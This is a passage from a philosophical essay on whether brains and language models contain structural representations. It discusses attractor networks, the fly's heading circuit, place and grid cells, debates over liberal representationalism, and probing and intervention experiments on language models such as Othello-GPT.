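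A neuron left to itself loses its excitation in a fraction of a second. In a well-known model by Sebastian Seung, neurons solve this problem by exciting one another. A simplified version treats the network as a single level of activity, r, measured from its value when the eyes look straight ahead:

τ dr/dt = −r + wr + u,

where τ is how long activity would last without feedback, w is the strength of the feedback and u is the incoming burst. If w is 1, the feedback exactly replaces what is lost, and r stays wherever the burst left it. If w is 0.9, the activity fades over a time of τ/(1 − w), which is ten times τ. With a τ of 0.1 seconds, the eyes would drift back to the centre within a few seconds.

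In the full network, the stable patterns of activity form a line, with one point on the line for each eye position. The activity returns to the line after a disturbance pushes it off, but stays at its new position if it is moved along the line. Theorists call such a network a line attractor.

Shagrir (2012), in *Structural representations and the brain*, used computational work on eye movements to argue that structural representation has a key role in connectionism and similar theories, contrary to Ramsey's claim that they posit few structural representations. Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, summarises a later version of the idea, in which a network models part of the world if its inputs and outputs stand in the same mathematical relation as the things they correspond to. In the eye-movement case, the network's position signal is the integral of its velocity signal,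 just as the eye's position is the integral of its velocity.

The relations among the network's states matter when the eyes move, but not while they are still. While the eyes are still, the muscles respond only to the present level of activity. If someone shuffled the levels and rewired the muscles to match, the eyes would hold their position just as well. But the next burst would send them to the wrong place. A burst adds the same amount to r from any starting point, so equal steps in r must match equal steps in eye position. The network is therefore more like consumer B than like a table, even though the muscles respond to one level at a time.

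Facchin objects that in such cases the resemblance holds between two processes, and that a process isn't a vehicle. Vehicles are the things a computation operates on, like the cards in a shuffle. This objection may disqualify the integrator as a structural representation on Gładziejewski's definition, but accurate eye movements still depend on the resemblance.

### The fly's compass

A fruit fly keeps track of its heading with neurons that meet in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of its brain. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged these neurons while a tethered fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a visual display. At any moment, one part of the ring was much more active than the rest. When the fly turned, this bump of activity moved round the ring by a corresponding angle. In the dark, the bump still followed the fly's turns, though errors built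 up, and it stayed in place when the fly stood still.

With a landmark straight ahead, the bump could be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the side in another, so its position didn't mean the same thing in every fly. But in all of them, the bump's movements matched the turns of the body. As with the four linked place cells in a square room, the pattern needs an anchor, which for the fly seems to be the sight of a landmark.

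The ring can therefore be wrong in two ways. The bump may be in the wrong place for the current heading, as it often is after a long walk in the dark. It may also move by the wrong amount, for example by 60° when the fly turns by 90°, and only this second kind of error is an error in how the states are related.

To investigate what maintains the bump, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) imaged the ring in head-fixed flying flies and used light to activate one part of it. A new bump appeared there and the old one vanished. The circuit then maintained the new bump and moved it naturally. These findings fit a ring attractor, a network in which each cell excites its neighbours while inhibition spreads around the whole ring, so that only one bump can survive. A ring attractor is like a line attractor with its ends joined, which suits headings because a full turn brings the fly back to its original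 heading.

Here the connections among cells do something that a weighted sum does not. Suppose two cells on opposite sides of the ring were exchanged, so that each took over the other's sensitivity to landmarks and its effect on steering but kept its old neighbours. A list would work as before, but in the ring, when a turning fly's bump reached one of these cells, the cells on either side would correspond to the wrong headings.

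Jonathan Green and colleagues (2019) tested whether flies steer by the bump. Their tethered flies would walk along a chosen bearing for hundreds of body lengths. While a fly was walking, the experimenters briefly rotated its bump. The fly's real heading hadn't changed, but the fly slowed down and turned off course, in the direction that would bring the bump back to where it had been.

Green and colleagues propose that the fly's brain compares the current heading with an internal goal and uses the sign and size of the difference to decide which way and how hard to turn. That would be a clear use of relations. A fly that distinguished 16 headings and 16 goals would need a table of 256 entries to do the same job without subtracting. The range of bearings that flies can hold makes subtraction more plausible, but a brain could conceivably store 256 entries.

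Rotating the bump replaced one state of the ring with another without changing the order of the states, so the experiment doesn't meet Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test. The compass is still a stronger case than the looming detectors, because Kim's experiment indicates that relations among the cells maintain the signal, and Green's indicates that the signal guides behaviour.

### Place cells and grid cells

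Experimenters have also changed behaviour by stimulating place cells. Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run through a virtual environment and lick for a reward at a certain location. They identified each mouse's place cells by imaging, then activated a few of them with light. When they activated cells for the rewarded location before the mouse reached it, the mouse was more likely to lick where it was.

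This is good evidence that place cells influence what an animal does, which recordings alone could not provide. But the mouse could do this without a map, by following the rule "lick when these cells fire", like the rat with the lever. Activity may have spread from the stimulated cells to others through their links, but the licking doesn't show whether it did. Changing only the links and then giving the mouse a choice between two routes would be more informative.

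Grid cells, in a neighbouring part of the brain, each fire at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module have patterns with the same spacing but shifted relative to one another. Richard Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded many hundreds of grid cells at once in rats and found that the joint activity of a module lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. When a rat walks one full spacing along one axis of the pattern, the activity returns to where it began, so movement in that direction traces a loop. Movement along a second axis traces another loop, and the two loops together make a torus.

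The match between the floor and the torus is many-to-one. Nearby places correspond to nearby points on the torus, but places a full spacing apart correspond to the same point. Several modules together can remove the ambiguity. Suppose that along a straight track, one module repeats every 30 cm and another every 50 cm. A rat that is 10 cm into a cycle of the first and 20 cm into a cycle of the second must be at 70 cm, or at 70 cm plus a multiple of 150 cm.

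Gardner and colleagues also found that cells kept their positions on the torus when the rat moved to another environment and when it slept. The relations among the cells therefore don't depend on what the rat currently senses, which suggests that they come from connections within the network. But the study recorded activity without altering it, so it doesn't show whether anything in the brain uses these relations.

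### The dispute over observation

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that representations are no longer merely something that theories posit. They say that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them. For a sensory representation, they ask for three things:

- The signal carries information about some state outside the system.
- A range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar external states.
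- The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

One of Thomson and Piccinini's main examples is MT, an area of the visual cortex in which nearly all neurons are tuned to the direction of motion. When experimenters electrically stimulated cells tuned to one direction, monkeys tended to respond as if they saw motion in that direction. Chemically inactivating the area severely impaired the monkeys' judgements of motion but left other visual judgements intact. Thomson and Piccinini don't discuss the neural representation of space, so their case doesn't rest on place cells. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini repeats their claim and adds that neuroscientists, not cognitive scientists, introduced the notion of representation, in the 19th century.

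Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that an electrode measures voltage. To conclude that the voltage is part of a representation, a researcher has to apply criteria like the three above, and those criteria are a theory of what representations are. She accepts that the experiments may support representational theories but argues that they do not advance the philosophical debate. This seems right, since Ramsey could accept every recording from MT and still call the cells relays.

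Facchin's disagreement with Thomson and Piccinini is narrower than their papers' titles suggest. He argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in the brain, as Gładziejewski's four conditions define it. He agrees that brains contain indicators but doubts that these are representations in any robust sense. The three criteria for sensory representations don't require the brain to use relations among its signals, so a graded detector can meet them. Both papers could therefore be right about MT.

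The two sides even cite the same experiment for opposite conclusions. In 2016, Hartmann and colleagues gave rats a prosthesis that detected infrared light all round the head and passed signals to the part of the cortex that responds to touch. Thomson and Piccinini say that scrambling the mapping from sensors to brain, after an animal had learned to use the device, left it disoriented. Facchin stresses that all the rats eventually did well, whether or not the arrangement of the sensors matched the map of the body in the cortex. (He notes that the experiment changed the cells' inputs as well as the order among them.)

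These findings are compatible. As with the heater's swapped readings, failure after scrambling doesn't show that a system uses relations. The rats' recovery suggests that they could learn new responses to the signals. They learned faster when the arrangement matched the body map, and Facchin asks why the match should matter only during learning. One possible answer is that a brain which treats neighbouring cells alike can extend what it learns about one sensor to the next. With a scrambled device, it would have to learn about each sensor separately, but could eventually do just as well.

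Facchin also objects to treating areas of the brain as maps because each symbol on a map should stand for one thing, while neurons respond to many. Cells in MT are sensitive to an object's position, size, speed and depth as well as its direction, and place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. He cites evidence that as the motor cortex develops after birth, more of its sites represent more than one limb. He argues that such sites seem to help control movement, which would mean that a less map-like arrangement goes with better performance.

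The three-cell example suggests a reply. The middle cell's rate fitted two directions, but the pattern across the cells fitted only one. An ambiguous cell can therefore belong to a population with a definite content, provided that patterns rather than single cells correspond to things in the world. Facchin accepts that sets of patterns can match sets of targets in structure, but he denies that this makes these sets structural representations. He argues that the parts of a single vehicle have to exist at the same time, and a brain area can't be in two patterns at once.

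That objection applies to the torus of grid-cell activity, whose points are patterns that occur at different times. It is harder to apply to the fly's compass, which Facchin doesn't discuss. The ring's cells and their connections all exist at once, and only the bump moves. Within one fly in familiar surroundings, places on the ring correspond roughly one-to-one to headings, and neighbouring places to headings a small turn apart.

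Facchin could answer that the bump is the vehicle and the wiring only explains how it moves. He also argues that connections generally can't be the parts of a map because each one stores bits of many contents, but this circuit is largely devoted to heading, so that description fits it poorly. The circuit seems more like a street map with a movable "you are here" pin, where the sheet is still a map even though the pin indicates only one location at a time.

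## Whether being a representation comes in degrees

The fly's compass has something in common with both a detector and a map, so it is tempting to say that representation comes in degrees. That could mean at least three things:

- Richness: some vehicles match their targets in more detail than others.
- Status: some things are more of a representation than others.
- Blurred kinds: detectors and structural representations are two kinds of thing, but some cases are hard to classify.

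Hardly anyone disputes the claim about richness, but it entails neither of the other two claims. A plan of a village with three houses has much less detail than a street atlas of London, but it is no less a representation. Both are maps, not two kinds of thing with a blurred boundary between them.

The claim that being a representation comes in degrees also differs from the claim that the boundary between kinds of representation is blurred. It may be hard to say whether the slow water behind a dam is a river or a lake, but it doesn't follow that the Danube is more of a river than the Thames. If being a representation came in degrees, one clear case could be more of a representation than another, just as one clearly hot day can be hotter than another.

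Nirshberg and Shapiro's springs decline gradually in richness, but this doesn't show that the coarsest spring is less of a representation than the finest. Morgan's comparison with baldness also concerned how rich a representation is, not whether something is a representation.

### Four scales

Systems that represent, or seem to, can vary in at least four ways: how many states they can distinguish, how many relations among those states they use, how far they can work without current input from the target, and how many consumers or uses their vehicles have.

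| | States | Relations used | Independence from input | Consumers and uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oil light** | two | none | none | a driver, who can stop, add oil or call a garage |
| **Thermostat** | many shapes of the strip, which the switch sorts into two groups | at most, above or below the set temperature | none | one switch |
| **Fly's heading circuit** | many positions of the bump | which headings are neighbours, and probably the angle to a goal | follows turns in the dark, with growing errors | steering, perhaps more |
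| **Rat's place system** | very many patterns of activity | nearness of places, probably for planning | can run through places where the rat is not | probably navigation and memory |

The rankings differ. The thermostat's strip has more states than the oil light, but the oil light has more uses, because its consumer is a person. A finely made strip might even have more distinguishable shapes than the fly's bump has positions, although the fly uses more relations.

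Other scales would produce further disagreements. For instance, the fly's ring is physically laid out more like a map than the rat's place system is. Artiga points out that neighbouring place cells in a rat's brain are no more likely to represent nearby places than any other two.

Someone could combine the scales into a single score, but the result would depend on how much each scale counted. Suppose the strip has 32 distinguishable shapes, which can carry 5 bits, and one use. The oil light can carry 1 bit, and the driver can use it in four ways. If each use is worth w bits, the scores are

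thermostat: 5 + w

oil light: 1 + 4w

The oil light scores higher whenever w is greater than 4/3. Nothing about the two devices determines what w should be.

One could avoid weights by ranking one system above another only if the first is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. That would put the rat's place system above the thermostat but leave the thermostat and the oil light unranked relative to each other.

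Artiga raises a related problem for strict definitions of structural representation. Sensitivity to relations, rich operations on vehicles and offline use can each occur without the others, so a concept that requires all of them may not pick out a natural group. He compares it to the concept of innateness, which the philosopher Paul Griffiths criticised for combining three ideas that can each apply without the others. A useful scientific category can rest on properties that often but don't always occur together, so the comparison isn't decisive. But defenders of the category would have to show that these three properties tend to occur together.

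### The cost of a liberal criterion

None of these scales settles where representation begins. An influential theory by the philosopher Ruth Millikan counts even quite simple states as representations. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, explains theories of this type with the stickleback, a fish whose males have red bellies in the mating season and attack other red-bellied fish. One mechanism in the fish, the sender, has the function of producing a certain neural state when a red belly is in view. Another, the receiver, has the function of producing an attack when it receives that state. A mechanism's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour earlier mechanisms of its type. On Millikan's theory, the neural state is a representation because it stands between a sender and a receiver with these functions.

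Adrenaline seems to meet the same conditions. The adrenal glands have the function of releasing it when an animal is in danger, and the heart has the function of beating faster when it arrives. One could say the same of saliva, which glands release when there is food in the mouth and which helps trigger swallowing. Some trees might qualify too, if they release a chemical during insect attacks and their neighbours have evolved to respond to it by strengthening their own defences.

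These results are odd, and they also raise a problem about explanation. The philosopher Peter Schulte gives the example of vasopressin, a hormone the brain releases when the blood is too concentrated. It makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. A physiologist who knows this can explain how the body keeps its blood at a healthy concentration, and what goes wrong when the hormone is missing. Adding that vasopressin represents the blood's concentration doesn't seem to explain anything more.

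But if vasopressin is a representation, a neuroscientist who reports that a rat's hippocampus contains representations may be saying only that one part of the rat responds to another as natural selection shaped it to. That is equally true of the rat's kidneys. On this reading, the claim would not help explain how rats find their way, which was its purpose.

In *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau (2011) recounts Ramsey's analogy for this problem. Suppose a biologist calls a structure in an organism a pump, but can say only that it absorbs a chemical. The structure sounds more like a sponge, and calling it a pump is wrong as well as unhelpful. Ramsey thought that overly general definitions of representation led to the same mistake. Under one such definition, a vase would represent the fact that it breaks when someone hits it.

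Millikan's theory doesn't go that far. Smoke, for example, doesn't represent fire on her account, because nothing has the function of producing smoke when there is a fire. But a great deal of ordinary biology still counts as representational, which is enough for the objection. Calling vasopressin a representation only to a slight degree wouldn't help, unless even a slight degree of representation explained something.

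### Does a simpler explanation exclude representation?

Artiga defends what he calls liberal representationalism, the view that many simple detectors are representations. One of the arguments he considers comes from Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla, who discuss the bacteria that steer by magnetosomes. Artiga reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Something is a representation only if treating it as one has some explanatory value.
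2. We can explain simple detectors completely in terms of correlations, functions and other non-representational properties.
3. If we can explain something completely in this way, treating it as a representation has no explanatory value.
4. Therefore, simple detectors are not representations.

Artiga's main objection is to the third step. On Millikan's theory, to be a representation is to stand between mechanisms with the right functions, so an explanation that mentions those functions doesn't compete with one that mentions representation. A chemist can explain why ice floats by describing H₂O molecules, without using the word "water", but that doesn't show that ice isn't water. The argument therefore assumes that theories like Millikan's are false, so it can't be used to refute them. Artiga also thinks the first step may be too strong. Representation should help explain the central cases,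 but a simple case could be a representation even if another description of it were more useful.

This answers the argument as he states it, but not the whole worry about vasopressin. The word "water" is useful because samples of water have much in common. It is much less clear that vasopressin and a rat's place cells have enough in common to make it useful to call both representations. In his reply to Artiga, *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), Schulte distinguishes this argument from what he considers the real explanatory challenge, which he says Artiga has not met.

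In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga argues that treating many detectors as representations helps to explain behaviour, guides research and leaves room for misrepresentation. The possibility of misrepresentation alone wouldn't distinguish detectors in the brain from hormones, since a body can also release vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water, when its blood is already too dilute.

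### Stricter tests

Another response is to draw the boundary where talk of representation begins to explain more. Artiga describes a version that Kim Sterelny proposed and Schulte developed. The piping plover, a shorebird, lures predators away from its nest with a distracting display. Different predators at different distances and angles can set off the display, so a list of the shapes that reach the bird's eye would leave out the danger to the nest that these situations have in common.

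Some ants, by contrast, carry away dead nestmates in response to particular chemical cues. When experimenters put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile. An explanation of this behavior needs to mention only the chemicals.

The plover's ability resembles perceptual constancy, in which an animal registers the same thing through different stimulation. A white plate looks white in both sunlight and shade, even though the eye receives much less light from it in the shade. Burge treats constancy as the mark of perceptual representation. Schulte similarly requires a representation to come from a process that has the function of registering something at a distance and can do so through a range of stimuli.

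The oil light fails the constancy test because it depends on a single switch. The fly's heading circuit seems to pass, because both landmarks and the fly's own turns can move the bump. But a burglar alarm that responds to either a breaking window or a footstep on a mat might pass too, if designed functions count. The groove in Ramsey's toy car fails, since no stimulus produces it. The test therefore doesn't separate detectors from maps.

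Artiga asks why the number of cues should matter at all to whether something is a representation. The number of cues also comes in degrees, and it isn't obvious why representation should begin when a system goes from one cue to two.

Patrick Butlin, who Artiga says wants stricter criteria, looks at how a system uses a state. A honeybee that smells a familiar flower in the hive may fly to a place where it has found such flowers. The bee presumably detects the scent through only one type of stimulus, so its internal state fails the constancy test. But the bee combines this state with its memory of the place, and it can learn to respond differently.

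Butlin proposes that a state with a producer and a consumer is a representation if one mechanism registers it and a separate mechanism produces the behaviour. The bee meets this condition because it can fly without smelling anything. The kidneys do not meet it, because the parts that respond to vasopressin belong to the mechanism that returns water to the blood.

This test is also hard to apply in some cases. A thermostat seems to pass if its furnace also has a manual switch, since the furnace can then heat the room without the strip. In a brain, the result may depend on whether we count the next step in a computation or a movement of the whole animal as the relevant behaviour.

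Rupert avoids the problem by asking only what makes something a mental representation. He takes no position on whether representation in general is everywhere or doesn't exist. He says a mental representation must help explain intelligent behaviour as part of a cognitive system, and its role must depend on distinctively cognitive processes, such as certain kinds of learning from error. On this view, vasopressin could be a representation without being a mental one, which makes a liberal criterion for representation much less objectionable. But some systems may be borderline cases of a cognitive system, so being a mental representation could still be a matter of degree.

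### How researchers use the word

Scientists' usage may not decide between these tests. Artiga quotes the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who calls the firing rates of the eyes' receptors the visual system's first representation of optical information, but Burge denies that the pattern of light registered on the retina is a representation.

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers about their use of the concept. They recruited participants by email and online advertising, and 736 people completed the survey. They excluded some respondents, for example for failing a question about what the study concerned, and set aside the few who identified as cognitive scientists. The reported statistics imply that about 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers remained.

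Each participant read about four experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, mainly of faces. Participants then rated six descriptions on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). The descriptions were that the brain activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it. Three of the experiments came in two versions, and each participant saw one version of each:

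| What differed between versions | Effect on whether the activity "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | very little |
| A response to faces only, or to houses too | psychologists agreed more when it was faces only; no significant effect for neuroscientists |
| A mere correlation with faces, or a role in a larger network too | none found |

In the remaining experiment, a brain area that responds to faces also responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were, on average, unwilling to call this a misrepresentation. Philosophers were less so, unsurprisingly, since most of them think that a representation must be able to misrepresent.

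A very large majority in each group said that cognition involves representations. Yet on average, neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity in the examples represented anything. Their answers clustered around the average, so they hadn't split into two camps. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

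Favela and Machery conclude that researchers' concept of representation may be imprecise, and they stay neutral on whether science should reform or drop it. Their 2022 preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo*, was blunter, describing some uses of the concept as unclear and confused. In a commentary on the study, Richmond (2023) argues that it would be premature to deny the concept a legitimate role in brain science just because it doesn't sort neural activity clearly. *Commentary on Favela and Machery* raises another possibility, that scientists tend to think of content in purely causal terms.

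The neutral answers are hard to interpret. A participant might choose the middle of the scale because she is unsure what "represents" means, wants to know more about the experiment, or thinks the activity is a representation to some degree. The scale measured only agreement, so it can't distinguish these reasons. All the examples concerned responses to stimuli, and none involved an animal planning a route, so the survey also doesn't show whether researchers would apply the word more readily to maps.

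The answers about function don't count directly against Millikan either, because the survey described what a brain area contributes to a larger network but left out whether natural selection had favoured the area for that contribution.

Usage can show whether a definition matches what scientists already mean, but not whether it picks out a useful category. People once commonly called whales fish, and a survey would have recorded this accurately without showing that whales and cod belong in the same category. Rupert makes a similar point about theories of content. A philosopher may stipulate a definition, as long as it keeps some connection with ordinary use, and then test it by what it helps to explain.

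A survey could still test whether researchers think representational status comes in degrees. Respondents would have to compare cases directly, such as a neuron that responds to faces and a rat's place system, and say whether one is more of a representation than the other or just represents more.

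## What a probe shows about a feature in a neural network

Researchers can read every unit in an artificial neural network, change any of them and run the same input again, whereas neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the cells in a rat's brain. This should make it easier to find out whether a network's internal states are indicators, parts of a map or neither. Researchers usually start by training a probe.

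### From activations to a prediction

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, written h. Real layers have thousands of units, but suppose one has just two and its activations are (2, 1). A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b.

If the activations are h = (2, 1) and the probe has weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5, the score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 5. When the score is positive, the probe predicts that some property is present, for example that the text is in French. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score rises as h moves in that direction. The fly's descending neurons seem to compute a similar sum, but a researcher fits the probe's weights to labelled examples and then tests the probe on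 new ones.

A probe's success puts a lower limit on mutual information, as Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains. If Z is the property, then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than the probe's expected loss, a measure of its error. If half the texts are French, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the language.

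*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that informational theories of representation explain why probes are relevant. But Dretske also required a system to recruit an indicator for some task, and a probe is something the researcher adds to read the network. A passenger might judge an engine's speed from the ripples in a cup of coffee, though no part of the car responds to the ripples. Similarly, the later layers of a network might not use the information that a probe reads.

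### Probes that memorise

A powerful probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. A probe can learn random tags only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

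| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was barely more accurate on the real task, and it learned an arbitrary list almost as well. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because each word's identity was easier to read from that layer.

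*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but argues that the control task may be too unlike language for a fair comparison. The task always gives "love" the same tag, although in English the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb.

Researchers still use the method and adapt it to check for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The paper therefore compares the probes with control probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes do better than the controls.

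According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means "carries information about". But the control task used to measure selectivity tests what the probe contributes, and even a perfectly selective probe might read information that the network never uses.

### Changing a feature

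To find out whether the network uses a feature, a researcher can change it and let the remaining layers run. The smallest change that brings a linear probe's score to zero is

h′ = h − [(w·h + b) / (w·w)] w.

In the two-unit example, this turns (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2). Subtracting twice as much gives (0.8, −0.6) and a score of −5, so the probe now predicts that the property is absent. If the network was translating from French and its translation stays the same, it probably wasn't relying on this direction.

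Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses a state that represents the subject as singular, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would also make the model worse at the task, but it wouldn't be evidence about singular and plural. Harding adds that no plausible probe should be able to detect the property after the change, since the network may not extract the information the way one particular probe does. The change should also leave other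 information roughly as it was. Real experiments only approximate these conditions, so their evidence for a representation can be stronger or weaker, but this doesn't imply that the state is more or less of a representation.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because one of its internal states represents "waltzes" as a verb. If changing that state to represent "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

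Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves this condition out and asks instead for a state that carries exploitable information and has a causal role in robust behaviour. He argues that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, because a driver who keeps to the highways does just as well with a map that gets only the highways right. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers the condition redundant for its purposes.

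One of Yetman's examples is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When experimenters held the feature at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and identified itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary levels, because the setting was so extreme.

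### Three rungs

None of these conditions distinguishes indicators from structural representations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that Harding's account of use concerns informational links. Yetman counts both correlations and structural correspondences as ways of carrying information. A test of use can't separate the two kinds of representation either, since a wrong reading makes the heater respond wrongly whether the consumer looks up an entry or subtracts.

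It therefore helps to separate three claims about a feature, each stronger than the one before:

1. The feature is decodable. A probe can read the property from activations it wasn't trained on.
2. The network uses the feature state by state. Changing the state changes the output in a way that fits the property.
3. The network uses relations among the states. Its success depends on how the states are related, and not only on what each one causes.

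A feature does not qualify as a recruited indicator if only the first claim is true of it. It qualifies if the second claim is true as well. Defenders of a difference in kind require the third claim to be true of a structural representation, and the swap test is one way to investigate that claim.

An experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Yetman describes, came close to such a test. They gave a language model 60 examples of colour names paired with numerical colour codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole set of pairings, so that each name had a new code but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairings randomly, it fell to 13%. The model evidently used relations among the colours, but the experiment rearranged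 only the model's inputs, so it doesn't show which internal states carried those relations.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick intervened inside a network. When a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, certain layers added a vector to the activations, and without that step the model would have answered "Poland". Adding the same vector in other contexts moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". A single step that works for many countries is more like subtraction than a table with an entry for each country. However, Williams reports that the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and he calls it speculative to suppose that the model works out the step by comparing an earlier country with its capital.

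The design of language models at least allows them to use relations. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, points to attention heads, components that compare the vectors for different words and pass information between them based on the comparison. Mallory argues, against Maley, that states with an ordered structure become structural representations only when some operation acts on the relations among them. Attention heads provide such operations, but showing that the relations they compare match anything in the world requires further evidence.

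### A board or a list of squares

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board, and it learned to continue games with legal moves.

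Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Li's group could read the board state from the network with non-linear probes but not with linear ones. The linear probes had error rates above 20%. Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", and linear probes became more than 99% accurate in the later layers, according to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*.

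Some simple algebra shows why the labels could matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

c = m × t.

A linear probe can read m or t if the activations carry each of them separately, but it can't compute their product from them, because no weighted sum of m and t equals it. So a probe may fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

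The second claim also holds for the squares. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Baldwin (2024) reports near-perfect results from simple edits of this kind in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*.

It is harder to say whether the network has a model of the board or 64 separate detectors. Yetman argues that the network can't be relying on a look-up table, because Li's group retrained it with a quarter of the possible games missing and its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time. That rules out a table of whole games, but not a table of local patterns, such as "this square is empty, the next two hold the opponent's discs, and the one after that holds mine". Counting one pattern for each of the 60 playable squares, each direction and each possible length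 of line gives 960 patterns. Given the state of every square, a table of these patterns would be enough to find every legal move in any game, including games missing from the training data.

Singh and colleagues found much that looks like such a table. They fitted simple rules about particular squares to the activity of individual neurons. In one layer, the rules accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They also took two patterns that each made the same move legal and silenced the neurons for one pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern was present, but in 0.8% of those where the other pattern made the move legal. So the neurons contribute to particular patterns, although in most positions the network still gave the move some probability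 without them.

A table like this doesn't need the states of neighbouring squares to be related in any special way. If someone swapped the directions that stand for squares B4 and F7, along with every connection that writes or reads them, the network would choose the same moves as before. A thermostat would likewise work the same if its codes were shuffled and its table changed to match.

Nirshberg and Shapiro could reply that the connections contain the layout, since the states that feed a single pattern neuron belong to squares in a line. But on Shea's account, a relation among vehicles has to exist independently of how the system reacts to them, and feeding the same pattern neuron seems to be only a fact about the reaction. For choosing moves, the rule-based neurons therefore look more like entries in a list than parts of a map.

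The rules don't explain the whole network, though. More than half the neurons in that layer didn't fit them well. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar's work on circuits that don't follow such rules, which carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next. If one of these circuits applied the same operation everywhere on the board, it would be a better candidate for structural representation.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them induce the layout of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. Finding the layout in all seven models makes it less likely to be a quirk of one network, but a network can contain the layout without using it.

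### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read locations and dates from language models' activations. As Williams describes the results, when a prompt was about an event, activity along a certain dimension fell between its levels for earlier and later events. The probes thus found an order among states that matched an order in the world. This seems closer to a map than 64 separate squares do. But so far it supports only the first claim, because a probe can find an order that the network doesn't use.

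Williams suggests that such a match could instead be a coincidence or a side effect of a match with something else. For example, texts about nearby cities may use similar words, so a network that relied only on patterns in text could have states that also matched the geography.

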